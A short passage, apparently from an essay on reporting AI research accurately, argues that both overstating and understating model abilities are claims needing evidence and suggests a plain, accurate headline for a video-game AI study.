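Understatement can be inaccurate too. Someone who dismisses a model's answers as "just imitation" makes a claim about how the model produced them, and needs evidence for it. If a model responds correctly to new moral facts, researchers should say so plainly, even if they don't know whether its process resembles a person's.

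Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases received more news coverage. An accurate headline doesn't have to be long or dull. "AI Learns How Two Groups Share Onions in a Video Game" is only one word longer than TUN's.
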